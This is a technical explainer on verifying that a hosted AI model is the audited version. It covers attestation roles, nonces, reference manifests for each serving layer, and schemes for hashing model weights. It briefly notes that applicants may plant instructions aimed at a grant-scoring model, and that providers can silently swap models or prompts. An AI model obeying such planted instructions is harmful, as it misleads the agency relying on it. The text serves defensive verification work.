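# Reference integrity manifests and standard attestation results for verifying AI models

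## The question attestation answers about a deployed model

In remote attestation, one computer proves to another, over a network, what hardware and software it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general design for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Its example uses include admitting laptops to a company network and authorising commands to a power grid. Engineers can apply the same design to a hosted AI model, to check that the model answering requests is the version someone approved. The check relies largely on two kinds of document. A reference integrity manifest is a signed, machine-readable list of the values that a correct report should contain. An attestation result is the signed verdict that a checking program issues after comparing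 the report with the list.

Attestation is needed because most customers reach a model through an API, an interface that lets a program send text to a company's servers and receive text back. The customer specifies a model by name but, as *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) observes, sees neither the weights (the learned numbers that make up most of a model) nor how the provider serves them. An auditor may approve a model in March, and by June the provider may be serving something else under the same name.

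Some of these changes are routine. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the company had used the name for several successive versions of the underlying model. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company rolled it back within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied, as Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*.

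Large models are expensive to run, which gives providers another motive for substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider might covertly run a different model from the one it bills for, or reroute requests to another variant when the requested one is busy. Outright substitution looks rare in the best recent sample. Parikh tested 96 endpoints (the addresses at which hosts offer a model) covering 13 open models, and 92 answered like the model they advertised. One endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was serving Google's Gemma 4. Legitimate variation is more common. Hosts declared four different numerical formats for the weights, and some declared none. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats this variation among honest providers as the main obstacle to detecting dishonest ones from their models' text alone.

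Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers that run public APIs and seven companies that host other developers' models. Seven of the nine developers publish quantitative safety results. None publishes information that would let an outsider verify that the model now answering requests is the one described in the safety documents.

### An approved model and two providers

Triage-1, an invented example, is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. It reads a patient's account of their symptoms and suggests how urgently a nurse should see the patient. An auditor tests it for a hospital and approves it. The approval covers four weight files, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the numbered units that the model processes), a chat template (which arranges instructions and messages into the single text that the model expects) and a system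 prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation).

The hospital doesn't have its own hardware for this, so it looks at two hosting companies. Provider A serves the approved files inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the next part explains. Provider B serves a quantised copy. It has rounded each weight in the approved files from 16 bits to 8, which roughly halves the memory needed and makes the service cheaper to run. Both companies list the product as "Triage-1".

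Provider B may be acting in good faith. A nurse may be unable to tell its copy's answers from the original's, or the rounding may have changed the answers in a few borderline cases. The hospital sees two endpoints with the same name, and someone has to decide whether to send patients' details to either of them.

### Digests, signatures and trusted execution environments

A cryptographic hash function computes a short, fixed-length fingerprint, called a digest, from a file of any size. SHA-256, for example, always produces a 256-bit digest. Identical files always give identical digests, changing a single bit gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same digest. An auditor who records the digests of Triage-1's four weight files has therefore identified those files exactly. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that an audit of conventional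 software such as firmware can cite a hash that determines the binary, whereas a hosted model's name only routes a request to a service. Comparing digests doesn't show how much two files differ, so one flipped bit looks the same as a different model.

Anyone can compute a digest and publish it, so the reader also needs to know who did. A digital signature is made with a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and the signer publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the document and that nobody has altered it since. Signatures can form chains, in which a chip manufacturer signs a statement about a processor's key and the processor then signs a report. A program that checks the chain has to start from a key it accepts without further proof, called its trust anchor.

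A provider could still cheat by signing correct digests computed from a clean copy of the files and then loading another model. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. It is hardware-isolated memory and processing whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter, and it can sign measurements of what it runs. A measurement is a recorded value, usually a digest, that describes one component. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes TEEs that protect a single process, such as Intel's SGX, from those that protect a whole virtual machine, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. In both designs, the private signing key is inaccessible from outside the protected environment. The signed measurements can be trusted only if this holds, because an attacker who obtains the key can forge them.

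*AI Identity* (2026) notes that a TEE will faithfully execute whatever code it receives. It would run Provider B's copy, or a model trained to give dangerous advice, and sign accurate measurements of either. The measurements become useful once someone who knows the expected values has written them down.

### Roles and messages

Birkholz and colleagues name the parties to an attestation and the messages that pass between them, but leave the message formats to other documents. The table applies their main roles to Provider A.

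| Role | What it does | In the Triage-1 case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence, the signed report on its hardware, software and loaded model | Provider A's server |
| Verifier | Compares evidence with reference values and policy, then issues an attestation result | A checking service that the hospital trusts |
| Relying party | Uses the attestation result to decide whether to trust the attester | The hospital's triage software |
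| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected values of measurements | The auditor, for the model; the firmware and software makers, for their own parts |
| Endorser | Signs statements about things that the evidence does not contain | The chip manufacturer, vouching that the processor protects its signing key |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. A chip manufacturer often acts as both endorser and reference value provider, and a hospital with the expertise could run its own verifier on the same machine as its triage software. Two further parties set policies, the verifier's owner for judging evidence and the relying party's owner for acting on results.

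Several reference value providers may contribute to one check. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), the draft of a standard manifest format, recommends that the party who knows a component best supply its values. The auditor of Triage-1 can supply values for the weight files but would be a poor source for the digest of a server's firmware. A verifier's policy may require an exact match with a reference value, or it may accept any value within a range or any member of a set.

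In one machine-learning example from the architecture, a manufacturer withholds a confidential model, or the key to decrypt it, until a customer's device proves that it can keep the model secret. The hospital's situation is the reverse. It is closer to another example in the document, where a healthcare system refuses to send patient records to a machine not known to be in a good state.

### One exchange in order

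Before the exchange, the auditor gives the verifier the digests of the approved files, the chip manufacturer supplies its endorsement, and the verifier stores the manufacturer's public key as a trust anchor. The hospital's software stores the verifier's public key as a trust anchor too. It treats Provider A's server as untrusted until it has an attestation result.

1. The hospital's software asks the verifier for a nonce, a random value that nobody could have predicted, and passes it to Provider A's server.
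2. The TEE on the server gathers the measurements of its software and of the loaded model, adds the nonce, and signs the whole. This is the evidence.
3. The server sends the evidence to the hospital's software, which forwards it to the verifier without interpreting it.
4. The verifier checks the signature back to the chip manufacturer's key, confirms that the nonce is the one it issued, and compares the measurements with the reference values. This comparison is the appraisal.
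5. The verifier signs an attestation result and returns it.
6. The hospital's software checks the verifier's signature, applies the hospital's own policy, and either sends the patient's details or refuses.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the same core checks for an AI system that scores funding applications. The signature must trace back to the hardware, and the TEE's measurement must match a reference manifest of the approved model, scoring rubric and prompt.

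Without the nonce, Provider A could record valid evidence on Monday, change the model on Tuesday and replay Monday's evidence for the rest of the year. With it, the verifier knows that the TEE signed after the nonce came into existence. Write NS for the time at which the verifier sent the nonce and RG for the time at which it generated the result. The evidence is fresh if

RG − NS < T,

where T is a threshold that the verifier's policy sets.

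Fresh evidence may still contain old measurements. A server might compute the digests of its weight files once, on loading them, and sign the stored values many times afterwards. Birkholz and colleagues therefore give a stricter test. If VG is the time at which the attester generated the value and EG the time at which it generated the evidence, the verifier can require

(RG − NS) + (EG − VG) < T.

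RG and NS come from the verifier's clock, and EG and VG come from the attester's, so the two clocks need not agree. But the verifier must trust the attester to report the interval between VG and EG correctly. Suppose Provider A measured Triage-1 three days ago and the verifier issues its result two seconds after sending the nonce. With a threshold of one day, the evidence is fresh but the digest inside it is too old. The digest's age matters if the TEE's software allows anyone to replace the model after the measurement.

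Signed timestamps would be simpler, but many TEEs have no trustworthy internal clock. A separate service could instead broadcast an identifier to all parties at intervals, so the verifier doesn't have to track a nonce for every request.

### Who carries the verdict

In the exchange above, the relying party sends the evidence to the verifier, much as an employer contacts a candidate's former employers. Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model. In their alternative, the passport model, Provider A's server deals with the verifier directly. The server receives a nonce, returns evidence, and gets back a signed attestation result, which it can store and show to any customer who asks.

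A passport spares the verifier repeated work. A provider with a thousand hospital customers could obtain one result and present it to all of them. No customer would need to contact the verifier or see the evidence, which can reveal details of the provider's systems. The drawback is that the customer receives an older judgment of the server and needs a way to tell how old it is. The verifier can put an expiry time in the result. The customer can also send the server a nonce, which the server signs together with the time that has passed since it produced the evidence.

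The choice affects which formats the parties need to share. A relying party that only forwards evidence doesn't need to understand it, so each chip manufacturer can keep its own evidence format as long as the verifier can read it. But in both models the relying party has to read the attestation result and act on it. In discussing the passport model, Birkholz and colleagues conclude that common standards matter more for results than for evidence.

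### The standing of IETF documents

Many of the formats that apply this design to AI models exist only as Internet-Drafts. According to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page, anyone can write a draft, the opinions in it are its authors' alone, and it has no formal status. A draft is valid for at most six months, and its authors may revise or replace it at any time, so a citation needs the revision number and date.

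An individual draft is one that no IETF working group has adopted. One example is *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026), which adapts EAT, the IETF's format for signed claims. Revision 01, dated 23 February 2026, is marked as individual and had an expiry date of 27 August 2026. Another individual draft, *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), proposes a signed record of one model response. Revision 02 is dated 5 July 2026 and expires on 6 January 2027.

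Working groups are the IETF's committees for particular technical areas, and the one for remote attestation is called RATS. When a group adopts a draft, it takes over the draft's development, and the file name normally changes to begin with "draft-ietf-" and the group's name. The manifest format mentioned above has been adopted as draft-ietf-rats-corim, and revision 11, dated 6 July 2026, expires on 7 January 2027. The draft by Voit and colleagues has also been adopted, and its revision 10, from May 2026, had an expiry date of 19 November 2026. Adoption does not guarantee publication. The IETF's document states include a last call for comments within the group and a review by the Internet Engineering Steering Group, as well as states for drafts that a group has parked or abandoned.

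A draft that completes the process becomes an RFC, a numbered document whose text, according to the IETF's *About RFCs*, never changes after publication. Corrections go into a separate list of errata. Some RFCs are Proposed Standards or full Internet Standards, while others are Informational or Experimental and are not standards. The attestation architecture is RFC 9334, published in January 2023 with Informational status. It has the consensus of the IETF community and defines the vocabulary that the later drafts share, but it does not define a message format that a product could implement.

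## The parts of an AI system that need reference values

The auditor of Triage-1 approved seven files, including the weights and the system prompt. To answer a patient, Provider A's server also needs processor firmware, and an operating system and a serving program between the hardware and the model. Provider A may also have put a filter in front of the whole system. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that providers update such layers on separate schedules. Whoever writes the manifest has to decide which layers get a reference value and how strict each value should be.

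### Kinds of reference value

An exact digest works well for a file that should never change, such as model weights. It works poorly for firmware, because a processor that received a security fix after the audit would fail the comparison even though the fix made it safer. CoRIM, the draft manifest format by Birkholz and colleagues, therefore offers several other kinds of reference value. Its latest revision, 12, is dated 1 November 2026 and is in the working group's last call for comments.

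The security version number is an integer that a manufacturer typically raises when it fixes a security flaw. A manifest can set a minimum. If the minimum is 8, firmware reporting 8 or 11 passes and firmware reporting 7 fails. The number must never go down, because reinstalling an old, flawed version is a form of attack. CoRIM also supports sets of allowed values, and ranges that can be open at one end. Flags are yes-or-no statements about how a component is running, such as whether it is in debug mode. A missing flag means the mode is unknown, so a manifest author who wants debugging off has to require that explicitly.

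CoRIM's general-purpose ranges and sets have no built-in meaning. An auditor could use a range to require that a model's temperature (a setting for how randomly it picks each next word) stay between 0 and 0.3, but a separate document, called a profile, would first have to define which entry stands for temperature. *Intel Profile for Remote Attestation* (Chinchilla, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) defines such entries for Intel hardware, with reference values that match by range or subset. It is an individual draft, and revision 07, dated 28 May 2026, was set to expire on 29 November 2026.

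### The layers of a deployed model

The table starts with the hardware and ends with the settings of a single request. A container image packages an application with the libraries it needs, and the inference engine is the program that loads the weights and computes answers. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that modifies a model. Retrieval fetches documents and adds them to the prompt, and tools are outside programs that the model can call. The rates of change are typical but vary between providers.

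| Layer | Reference value | Who knows it | How often it changes | What a verifier misses without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU firmware | Minimum security version; debug flag off | Chip manufacturer | A few times a year | A known flaw that exposes protected memory |
| GPU firmware and driver | Digests for each accepted release | GPU manufacturer | With every release | Altered firmware, or a GPU with its protections off |
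| TEE launch state | Exact digest of the initial memory, plus required flags | Builder of the virtual machine | With every build | Start-up code that lets the host in |
| Operating system and container image | Exact digest, or a set of recent builds | Whoever builds the image, usually the provider | Monthly or faster | Software that copies messages or reports false digests |
| Inference engine | Set of tested versions, with precision settings | The engine's developers, or a provider that builds its own | Every few weeks | Rounding of the weights after loading |
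| Weights | Exact digest of every file | Model developer | With a new model version | A different or altered model |
| Tokenizer | Exact digest | Model developer | Rarely | Text that reaches the model as the wrong units |
| Chat template | Exact digest | Model developer, or a provider that edits it | Occasionally, for corrections | Instructions lost or put in the wrong place |
| Adapters | Exact digests, or an empty list | Whoever trained them | With each round of training | New behaviour on top of approved weights |
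| System prompt | Exact digest | Whoever wrote it | On any day | New instructions |
| Safety filters | Digests of the filter's model and rules; a range for thresholds | The filter's operator | As new kinds of abuse appear | A filter that someone has weakened or switched off |
| Retrieval sources | Digest of a fixed collection, or the publisher's public key | The collection's publisher | From yearly to every minute | False or altered documents |
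| Tools | Allowed set of addresses; digests of the tools' descriptions | Tool operators and the system's owner | Whenever an operator updates one | A route by which data can leave |
| Sampling settings | Exact values or ranges | The auditor who tested with them | Possibly with every request | More erratic answers |

A reference value for a layer helps only if the verifier compares it with something an attacker cannot choose. WhatsApp's Private Processing, a Meta service that runs AI features on users' messages inside TEEs, checked the patch level of its AMD processors' firmware. But it took the level from the firmware's own report without checking it against AMD's certificate, according to *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) by Trail of Bits, the security firm that audited the service. Compromised old firmware could therefore have reported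 a recent level.

A digest of the image alone does not cover the inputs that the image reads as it starts. The same audit found that the launch measurements left out one such input, the tables that the host gives a virtual machine to describe its hardware. A malicious host could add its own table and read messages or encryption keys from memory while the attestation report still verified. Meta now uses a start-up program that checks the tables' signatures, so tampering changes the measurement. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026) also lists a similar attack through environment variables, the settings a program reads as it starts.

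Two other findings on that list concern who can confirm a value. Meta's images were not reproducible, so an outsider who compiled the same source code would get different bytes and could not derive the expected digest independently. The evidence was also not tied to Meta's own machines, so someone else's genuine AMD processor might have produced it. Checking processor identities against an allowed set would rule that out. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes something similar, an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its fleet.

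For GPUs, NVIDIA generates reference values as part of each driver and firmware build, signs them and serves them from a central repository. They cover the firmware, the driver's microcode, fixed hardware settings, and start-up and running states. In Intel's scheme for servers with both CPUs and GPUs, two independent verifiers check the CPU and the GPU. Leaving out the GPU is a serious omission when most of a model's computation happens there. Tsyrulnikov's receipt format covers only the CPU, and the draft forbids presenting a receipt as proof that the GPU was in its protected mode.

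Tsyrulnikov also notes that quantisation and other run-time optimisations can make the running model differ numerically from the files that were hashed. Provider A could load the approved 16-bit weights, round them to 8 bits in memory and still report four correct digests. A verifier could detect this only with a reference value for the engine and its precision settings.

The AI-specific drafts cover the lower rows of the table least. The profile by Messous has fields for a digest of the model, a digest of the policy on inputs, the interfaces an agent may call and a list of its software dependencies, but leaves prompts and tools to future work. Tsyrulnikov's draft names the system prompt and sampling settings only as candidates for separate fields in a later version. These layers are the easiest to change, since a new system prompt takes one edit to a text file. Practice is a little ahead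 of the drafts. NCC Group (2025), another security firm that reviewed the WhatsApp service, examined transparency proofs for prompts alongside those for TEE images. CyberInsider reports that the service used one model to write the summaries and a separate internal model to filter content, so the filter is a layer with its own weights.

### A published manifest for grant evaluation

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes a small, complete manifest for a public agency that uses a model to score funding applications against a rubric, with a human panel making the final decision. The agency keeps the model and rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to the scoring system. An appeal board still needs to know that the agency used the versions it declared.

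The manifest holds four digests, for the model, the rubric, the prompt template and the runtime (the inference software). The agency signs it when it adopts the evaluation policy and enters it in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can edit without detection. This makes the digests public while the files stay private. Because the log fixes the date, the agency cannot run a different configuration and later redefine the correct one to match. A verifier independent of the agency compares the TEE's measurement with the manifest. The check fails whether someone substitutes a component deliberately or a clerk loads an outdated rubric by mistake.

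The paper describes a design but reports no working system, and it leaves some details open. The TEE joins its measurements into a hash chain, in which each digest depends on the one before, so a verifier can't tell from a mismatch in the final value which component changed. The chain also includes "security-critical configuration", but the manifest lists no digest for it, and a verifier would need that fifth value to recompute the chain.

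Another layer, a cleaning step, runs outside the TEE before an application reaches the model. It strips hidden text and flags passages that look like instructions to the model. The manifest has no entry for the step's rules, which will need updating as applicants find new tricks. Instead, the design records a digest of each application before and after cleaning, so that an auditor can check the result against policy.

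The paper favours having a regulator, a standards body or a consortium keep the manifest, because an agency that maintains the definition of its own correct behaviour has a conflict of interest. A transparency log exposes later edits, but it can't correct a poor choice made at the start.

### How much to include

Suppose the manifest for Triage-1 lists only the four weight files. Provider A then adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to avoid recommending same-day appointments. All four digests still match, so the hospital's software keeps sending patients to a system that is no longer the one approved.

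Suppose the manifest gives one exact digest for every layer. Provider A patches its operating system monthly, its inference engine every two weeks and its GPU driver every quarter. That causes up to 42 mismatches a year (12 + 26 + 4), even though no one has changed the model. The hospital can refuse service each time, or have staff approve the mismatches until they stop reading them. Worse still, Provider A might hold back security patches to keep its digests stable.

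A measurement can differ from its reference value for harmless reasons. For example, NVIDIA introduced a repair for certain GPUs that permanently switches off faulty memory channels. The repair changed the hardware's measurements, and older drivers did not recognise the new values as legitimate, so attestation failed until the operator installed a newer driver. NVIDIA had to publish an advisory that customers could show to their security teams.

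Companies differ in how much of a system they cover. Apple says users must be able to verify every component from firmware to application code, which is easier for a company that controls much of its own software. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* limits the manifest for network cards to measurements that affect the device's security. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* includes only values that stay the same across machines and configurations, since values that vary cannot all be listed in advance.

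Which components a manifest should cover depends on the claim it has to support. An auditor's finding that Triage-1 gives sound advice depends on everything that can change an answer, from the inference engine to the sampling settings. A promise that nobody can read patients' messages depends more on the firmware and operating system. The hospital wants both assurances, and the firmware and operating system matter to the auditor's finding too, because a compromised operating system could report the approved digests while serving another model. But the two groups of components can follow different rules. A verifier can reasonably accept newer firmware if the manufacturer has signed it, whereas a new chat template should wait until somebody has tested the model with it.

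That requires separate values for each layer, with each supplier signing its own. An IETF wiki page shows that NVIDIA's public service does this, with a manifest for each version of a GPU driver, a GPU's start-up firmware, a network card or a switch. Separate values also help after an incident. In late December 2025, there were reports that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed as the remedy. A dated record of each layer's values would narrow down the possible versions.

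Allowed sets accommodate routine updates, but they also admit untested combinations. If the manifest accepts three engine versions, two chat templates and two GPU drivers, it accepts 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 systems, and the auditor may have tested only four of them. For one kind of grouped digest, CoRIM explicitly accepts every combination when each object has several acceptable values. An auditor who wants to accept only the tested combinations has to list each one.

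Sets of reference values also become outdated, because a provider can return to any version still on the list, including one with a flaw discovered last week. Expiry dates address this. For example, an engine version might be acceptable until the end of March, after which the auditor renews it or lets it lapse. CoRIM has a separate document type, the concise tag list, that states which sources of reference values are currently active. The drawback of expiry dates is that a sound system starts to fail verification if the auditor forgets to renew its values.

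### Components without a stable digest

Some components change too quickly for anyone to approve each version. If Triage-1 consulted a hospital's treatment guidelines, the hospital could freeze each edition and publish its digest. But if Triage-1 searched the web, nobody could list in advance the pages it would find, so a manifest could cover only the retrieval software, the permitted sources and the public keys for checking publishers' signatures. A signature shows where a page came from, but not whether its advice has changed since the audit.

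The system can still record material after retrieving it. The grant design does this with applications, since the agency cannot know beforehand what applicants will submit. It stores digests of the original file, the cleaned text and the full model input. Tsyrulnikov suggests similar digests for retrieved documents and for a log of tool calls. The serving software would report these digests itself, and an outsider could confirm them only by holding the same documents.

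Remote tools raise a related problem, because an operator can replace the program behind a tool without changing its address. Expected values for sampling settings are easy to write down but hard to confirm. If the expected temperature is 0, a verifier can reject a receipt showing 0.9, but it generally can't rerun the request to check a reported 0, because production hardware doesn't reproduce its results bit for bit.

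### The values for Triage-1

Triage-1 uses no adapters, retrieval or tools, so its list of reference values is shorter than most. The list still needs an empty entry for each, because otherwise Provider A could add any of the three without causing a mismatch.

- **CPU:** a minimum firmware security version and debug mode off, from the chip manufacturer; an allowed set of processor identities, from Provider A.
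- **GPU:** digests for the two most recent approved releases of the firmware and driver, from the GPU manufacturer, and protected mode on.
- **Launch state, operating system and container image:** exact digests of the current and previous builds, valid for 60 days, from Provider A, with source code from which the auditor can reproduce them.
- **Inference engine:** the versions the auditor tested, with weights held at 16 bits.
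- **Model files:** six exact digests from the auditor, for the four weight files, the tokenizer and the chat template.
- **System prompt:** one exact digest, from the auditor.
- **Safety filter:** digests of Provider A's filter model and rules, and the lowest and highest thresholds at which the auditor tested them.
- **Adapters, retrieval sources and tools:** three empty lists.
- **Sampling settings:** a temperature of exactly 0 and a permitted range for the maximum length of an answer, from the auditor.

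## How the digest of a model's weights is computed

The auditor's list for Triage-1 has a separate digest for each of the four weight files, but a running server may be able to report only one value for the whole model. The receipt format in Tsyrulnikov's draft, for example, has a single 32-byte field for this value. Many files can be reduced to one value in several ways, which give different results for the same model.

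### From four files to one value

The draft names three schemes. F₁ to F₄ stand for the contents of the four files, H for SHA-256, and ∥ for joining two pieces of data end to end.

- **sha256-single** is the digest of one weight file: H(F₁).
- **sha256-concat** is the digest of all the weight files joined in alphabetical order of filename: H(F₁ ∥ F₂ ∥ F₃ ∥ F₄).
- **sha256-manifest** is the digest of a list, which gives the digest of each file.

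A Merkle tree is a fourth method, which the draft leaves out. It starts with a digest of each piece of data, called a leaf. It then joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one digest remains, called the root. For Triage-1's four files, with hᵢ = H(Fᵢ), the formula is

root = H( H(h₁ ∥ h₂) ∥ H(h₃ ∥ h₄) ).

The leaves of the tree can be whole files, fixed-size blocks or tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up a model's layers). A tree with n leaves needs log₂ n rounds of pairing, rounded up.

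The methods give different results for the same weTriage-1 files. The table shows the first eight hexadecimal characters of each result for a simplified example in which the four weight files contain only the letters a, b, c and d, respectively.

| Method | Input to the last hashing step | Start of the result |
|---|---|---|
| sha256-single, on the first file | a | ca978112 |
| sha256-concat | abcd | 88d4266f |
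| sha256-manifest | A list of four digests | Depends on the list's layout |
| Merkle tree over the files | Two digests, each covering two files | 14ede5e8 |

Two digests are comparable only if the same scheme produced them. A verifier that expected 88d4266f and received 14ede5e8 would report that the model had changed, although both values are digests of the same four letters.

The schemes also differ in what they cover. The single-file scheme suits a model that comes in one file. On Triage-1 it would cover a quarter of the weights, and a provider could replace the other three files without changing the digest. Joining the files covers all the weights but leaves out the tokenizer and the chat template. It also ignores the boundaries between files, so two files containing "ab" and "cd" give the same digest as the original four. The digest also depends on filenames, because the files are joined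 in alphabetical order. That order puts "part-10" before "part-2", so a harmless renaming can change the digest.

A manifest can include the tokenizer and configuration, and anyone with the list of file digests can find which file caused a mismatch. But Tsyrulnikov's draft doesn't specify the list's layout. Two auditors who write the same six digests in a different order, or with different spacing, get different values under the same scheme name, so they would have to publish the list along with its digest.

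Under the draft, stating the scheme is optional. If a receipt omits it, the verifier can still compare the digest with one it already trusts, but it can't recompute the digest from the files. A verifier must reject any scheme name it doesn't recognise, and implementers may not invent new ones. A provider that uses a Merkle tree therefore has to leave out the scheme name when it reports the root.

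The term "Merkle tree" doesn't fully specify how to combine digests. If a round has an odd number of them, the designer must decide how to handle the one left over. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a system for checking models on graphics processors, adds a padding digest. RFC 6962, which describes public logs of website certificates, instead splits the leaves unevenly. It also puts one marker byte in front of leaves and a different one in front of pairs, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as a piece of data. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft that expired on 2 October 2026, adopts the RFC 6962 tree for training documents. For weights, it calls for a Merkle root over the layers but doesn't specify which kind of tree to use.

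### Different files with the same numbers

All of these methods start from the bytes in a file, and a weight file holds more than weights. In safetensors, a common format for open models, a header gives each tensor's name, number format, shape and position, and can also hold free-text notes. Editing a note changes the file's digest, as does saving the model again with software that arranges the header differently. Re-sharding the model, which means dividing the same tensors among a different number of files, such as eight instead of four, also changes the digests. In all three cases, the weights keep their values and the model behaves as before.

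One remedy is canonical serialisation, a set of rules that turns a given model into exactly one sequence of bytes. Everyone who starts from the same weights then hashes the same bytes, however their files are arranged. In practice, this means hashing tensors instead of files.

The rules for computing the digest must first specify the number format, because the same value can have different bytes in different formats. In the 16-bit formats float16 and bfloat16, for example, the value 1 is 3C00 and 3F80 respectively. The rules must also specify the byte order, because many machines store the less significant byte first and would write 3C00 as 003C. The input must include each tensor's shape, since the same six numbers can form a table of two rows or three. Some language models use the same tensor to read input words and to choose output words. Some files store that tensor once and others store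 it twice, so the rules must specify how many times to include it.

Sharif's draft calls for hashing the tensors "in canonical order" but doesn't define that order. Gan and Ghodsi's algorithms go through the tensors in the order the model's dictionary lists them and compute the digest from their values alone. If someone swapped the names of two tensors of the same size and left the values in place, this digest would stay the same, but the software would load each set of weights into the wrong part of the model.

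A rule that avoids these problems could compute, for each tensor,

tᵢ = H( nameᵢ ∥ formatᵢ ∥ shapeᵢ ∥ dataᵢ ),

sort the results by name, and build a Merkle tree over them. Each field would need its length in front of it. Otherwise a byte could move from the end of one field to the start of the next without changing the digest.

A large advantage of hashing files is that it covers everything the loading software reads. Files in the older pickle format can run code when a program opens them, and a digest of the tensors alone would miss malicious code added to such a file. The strictness of file digests is also fairly easy to accommodate. If Provider A wants eight files instead of four, the auditor can confirm that every number is the same and publish a second set of digests. Provider B's 8-bit copy is harder to handle because its numbers differ from the original's.

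### OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a specification for signing models that builds on the manifest approach. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer presented it in June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The open-source project Sigstore maintains the software that implements the specification, and Sigstore's *model_signing* documents version 1.1.1.

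The software computes a digest of every file in the model's directory, including the tokenizer and configuration. SHA-256 is the default, according to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, and BLAKE2 and BLAKE3 are alternatives. For large files, the signer can hash shards of 1 GB each, which lets several processors work on one file but makes the list of digests longer. The library supports only files and shards, though its developers mention tensors as a possibility for future releases.

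The signer then signs the list. According to the package description for *model-signing 1.1.1*, an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software, pairs each file path with its digest. An envelope adds the signature, and an outer bundle adds the material needed to check it, such as a certificate. The bundle is a separate file, so signing does not change the model's own files. Signers can use an ordinary private key, a company certificate, or Sigstore's own service. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate tied to an identity such as an email address, so there is no long-lived key for an attacker to steal.

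To verify a model, the software checks the signature, computes a new list from the files on disk and compares it with the signed list. A missing, altered or added file causes a mismatch.

Users can exclude files from the comparison. By default the software ignores only files belonging to Git, a system for tracking changes to code, but a signer can exclude others, such as the README. IBM, which signs its Granite models, gives customers a verification command that skips two Git paths. Users are supposed to exclude only files that don't affect the model's behaviour, but the software relies on them to judge which files those are. If someone excluded Triage-1's chat template, Provider A could rewrite it and the signature would still verify. An auditor who relies on a developer's signature should therefore read the list of signed files as well as verify the signature.

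An OMS signature contains a list of many digests, but a receipt needs a single value. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests putting the list into a canonical form and computing a root digest from it, which other documents can then cite. The root digest has to be computed from the list rather than the whole signature bundle, because the signature or certificate in the bundle generally changes each time the same list is signed.

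CoSAI reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has come with an OMS signature. HiddenLayer lists Google's model-sharing site, Kaggle, as another adopter of the format. The publisher of the files makes these signatures. The hospital wants to know which files its auditor tested, so the auditor would have to sign its own list, which the same software can produce.

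### How long hashing takes

SHA-256 works through a file 64 bytes at a time, and each step needs the result of the one before. Extra processors can't speed up the hashing of a single file unless the data is split into pieces with separate digests, as in sharding or a Merkle tree.

Suppose Triage-1 has four weight files of 100 GB each, which hold 200 billion weights in total at two bytes per weight. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that one CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each. At that rate, 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, hashing Triage-1's 400 GB would take roughly two and a half to five minutes.

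Gan and Ghodsi measured hashing speeds on both kinds of processor. On a CPU, GPT2-XL, an older model that takes up 8.6 GB, needed up to 26 seconds depending on the hash function. Their GPU version is a Merkle tree whose leaves are blocks of 8,192 bytes. Each of the GPU's many threads hashes one block, and a second program combines the digests in pairs. A model's tensors usually lie scattered across GPU memory, so the researchers tried three ways of feeding them in:

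- **Coalesced:** copy all the tensors into one continuous stretch of memory and divide that into blocks. For GPT2-XL the copy takes another 8.6 GB.
- **Per-layer:** build a tree for each tensor, then another tree over their roots. This needs only 54 MB of extra memory and gives a digest for each tensor, but it is usually the slowest of the three.
- **In-place:** read each tensor where it lies, starting a new block at the beginning of each one. This also needs 54 MB and is usually the fastest.

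The three arrangements will usually give different roots for the same model, because the blocks begin in different places or the trees have different shapes. For a given arrangement, Gan and Ghodsi got identical digests on four types of NVIDIA GPU.

The in-place version ran between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU, with the largest speedup for GPT2-XL using the SHA3 hash function. With SHA-256, the speedup on the same GPU was at most about 30 times, because modern CPUs have special instructions for that function. Dividing 26 seconds by 269 gives about a tenth of a second for GPT2-XL, or roughly 90 GB per second.

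| Method | Speed | Time for 400 GB |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, slowest result in Gan and Ghodsi's tests | 0.33 GB/s | 20 minutes |
| CPU, SHA-256, from Spoczynski and Melara's estimate | 1.4 to 2.8 GB/s | 2.4 to 4.8 minutes |
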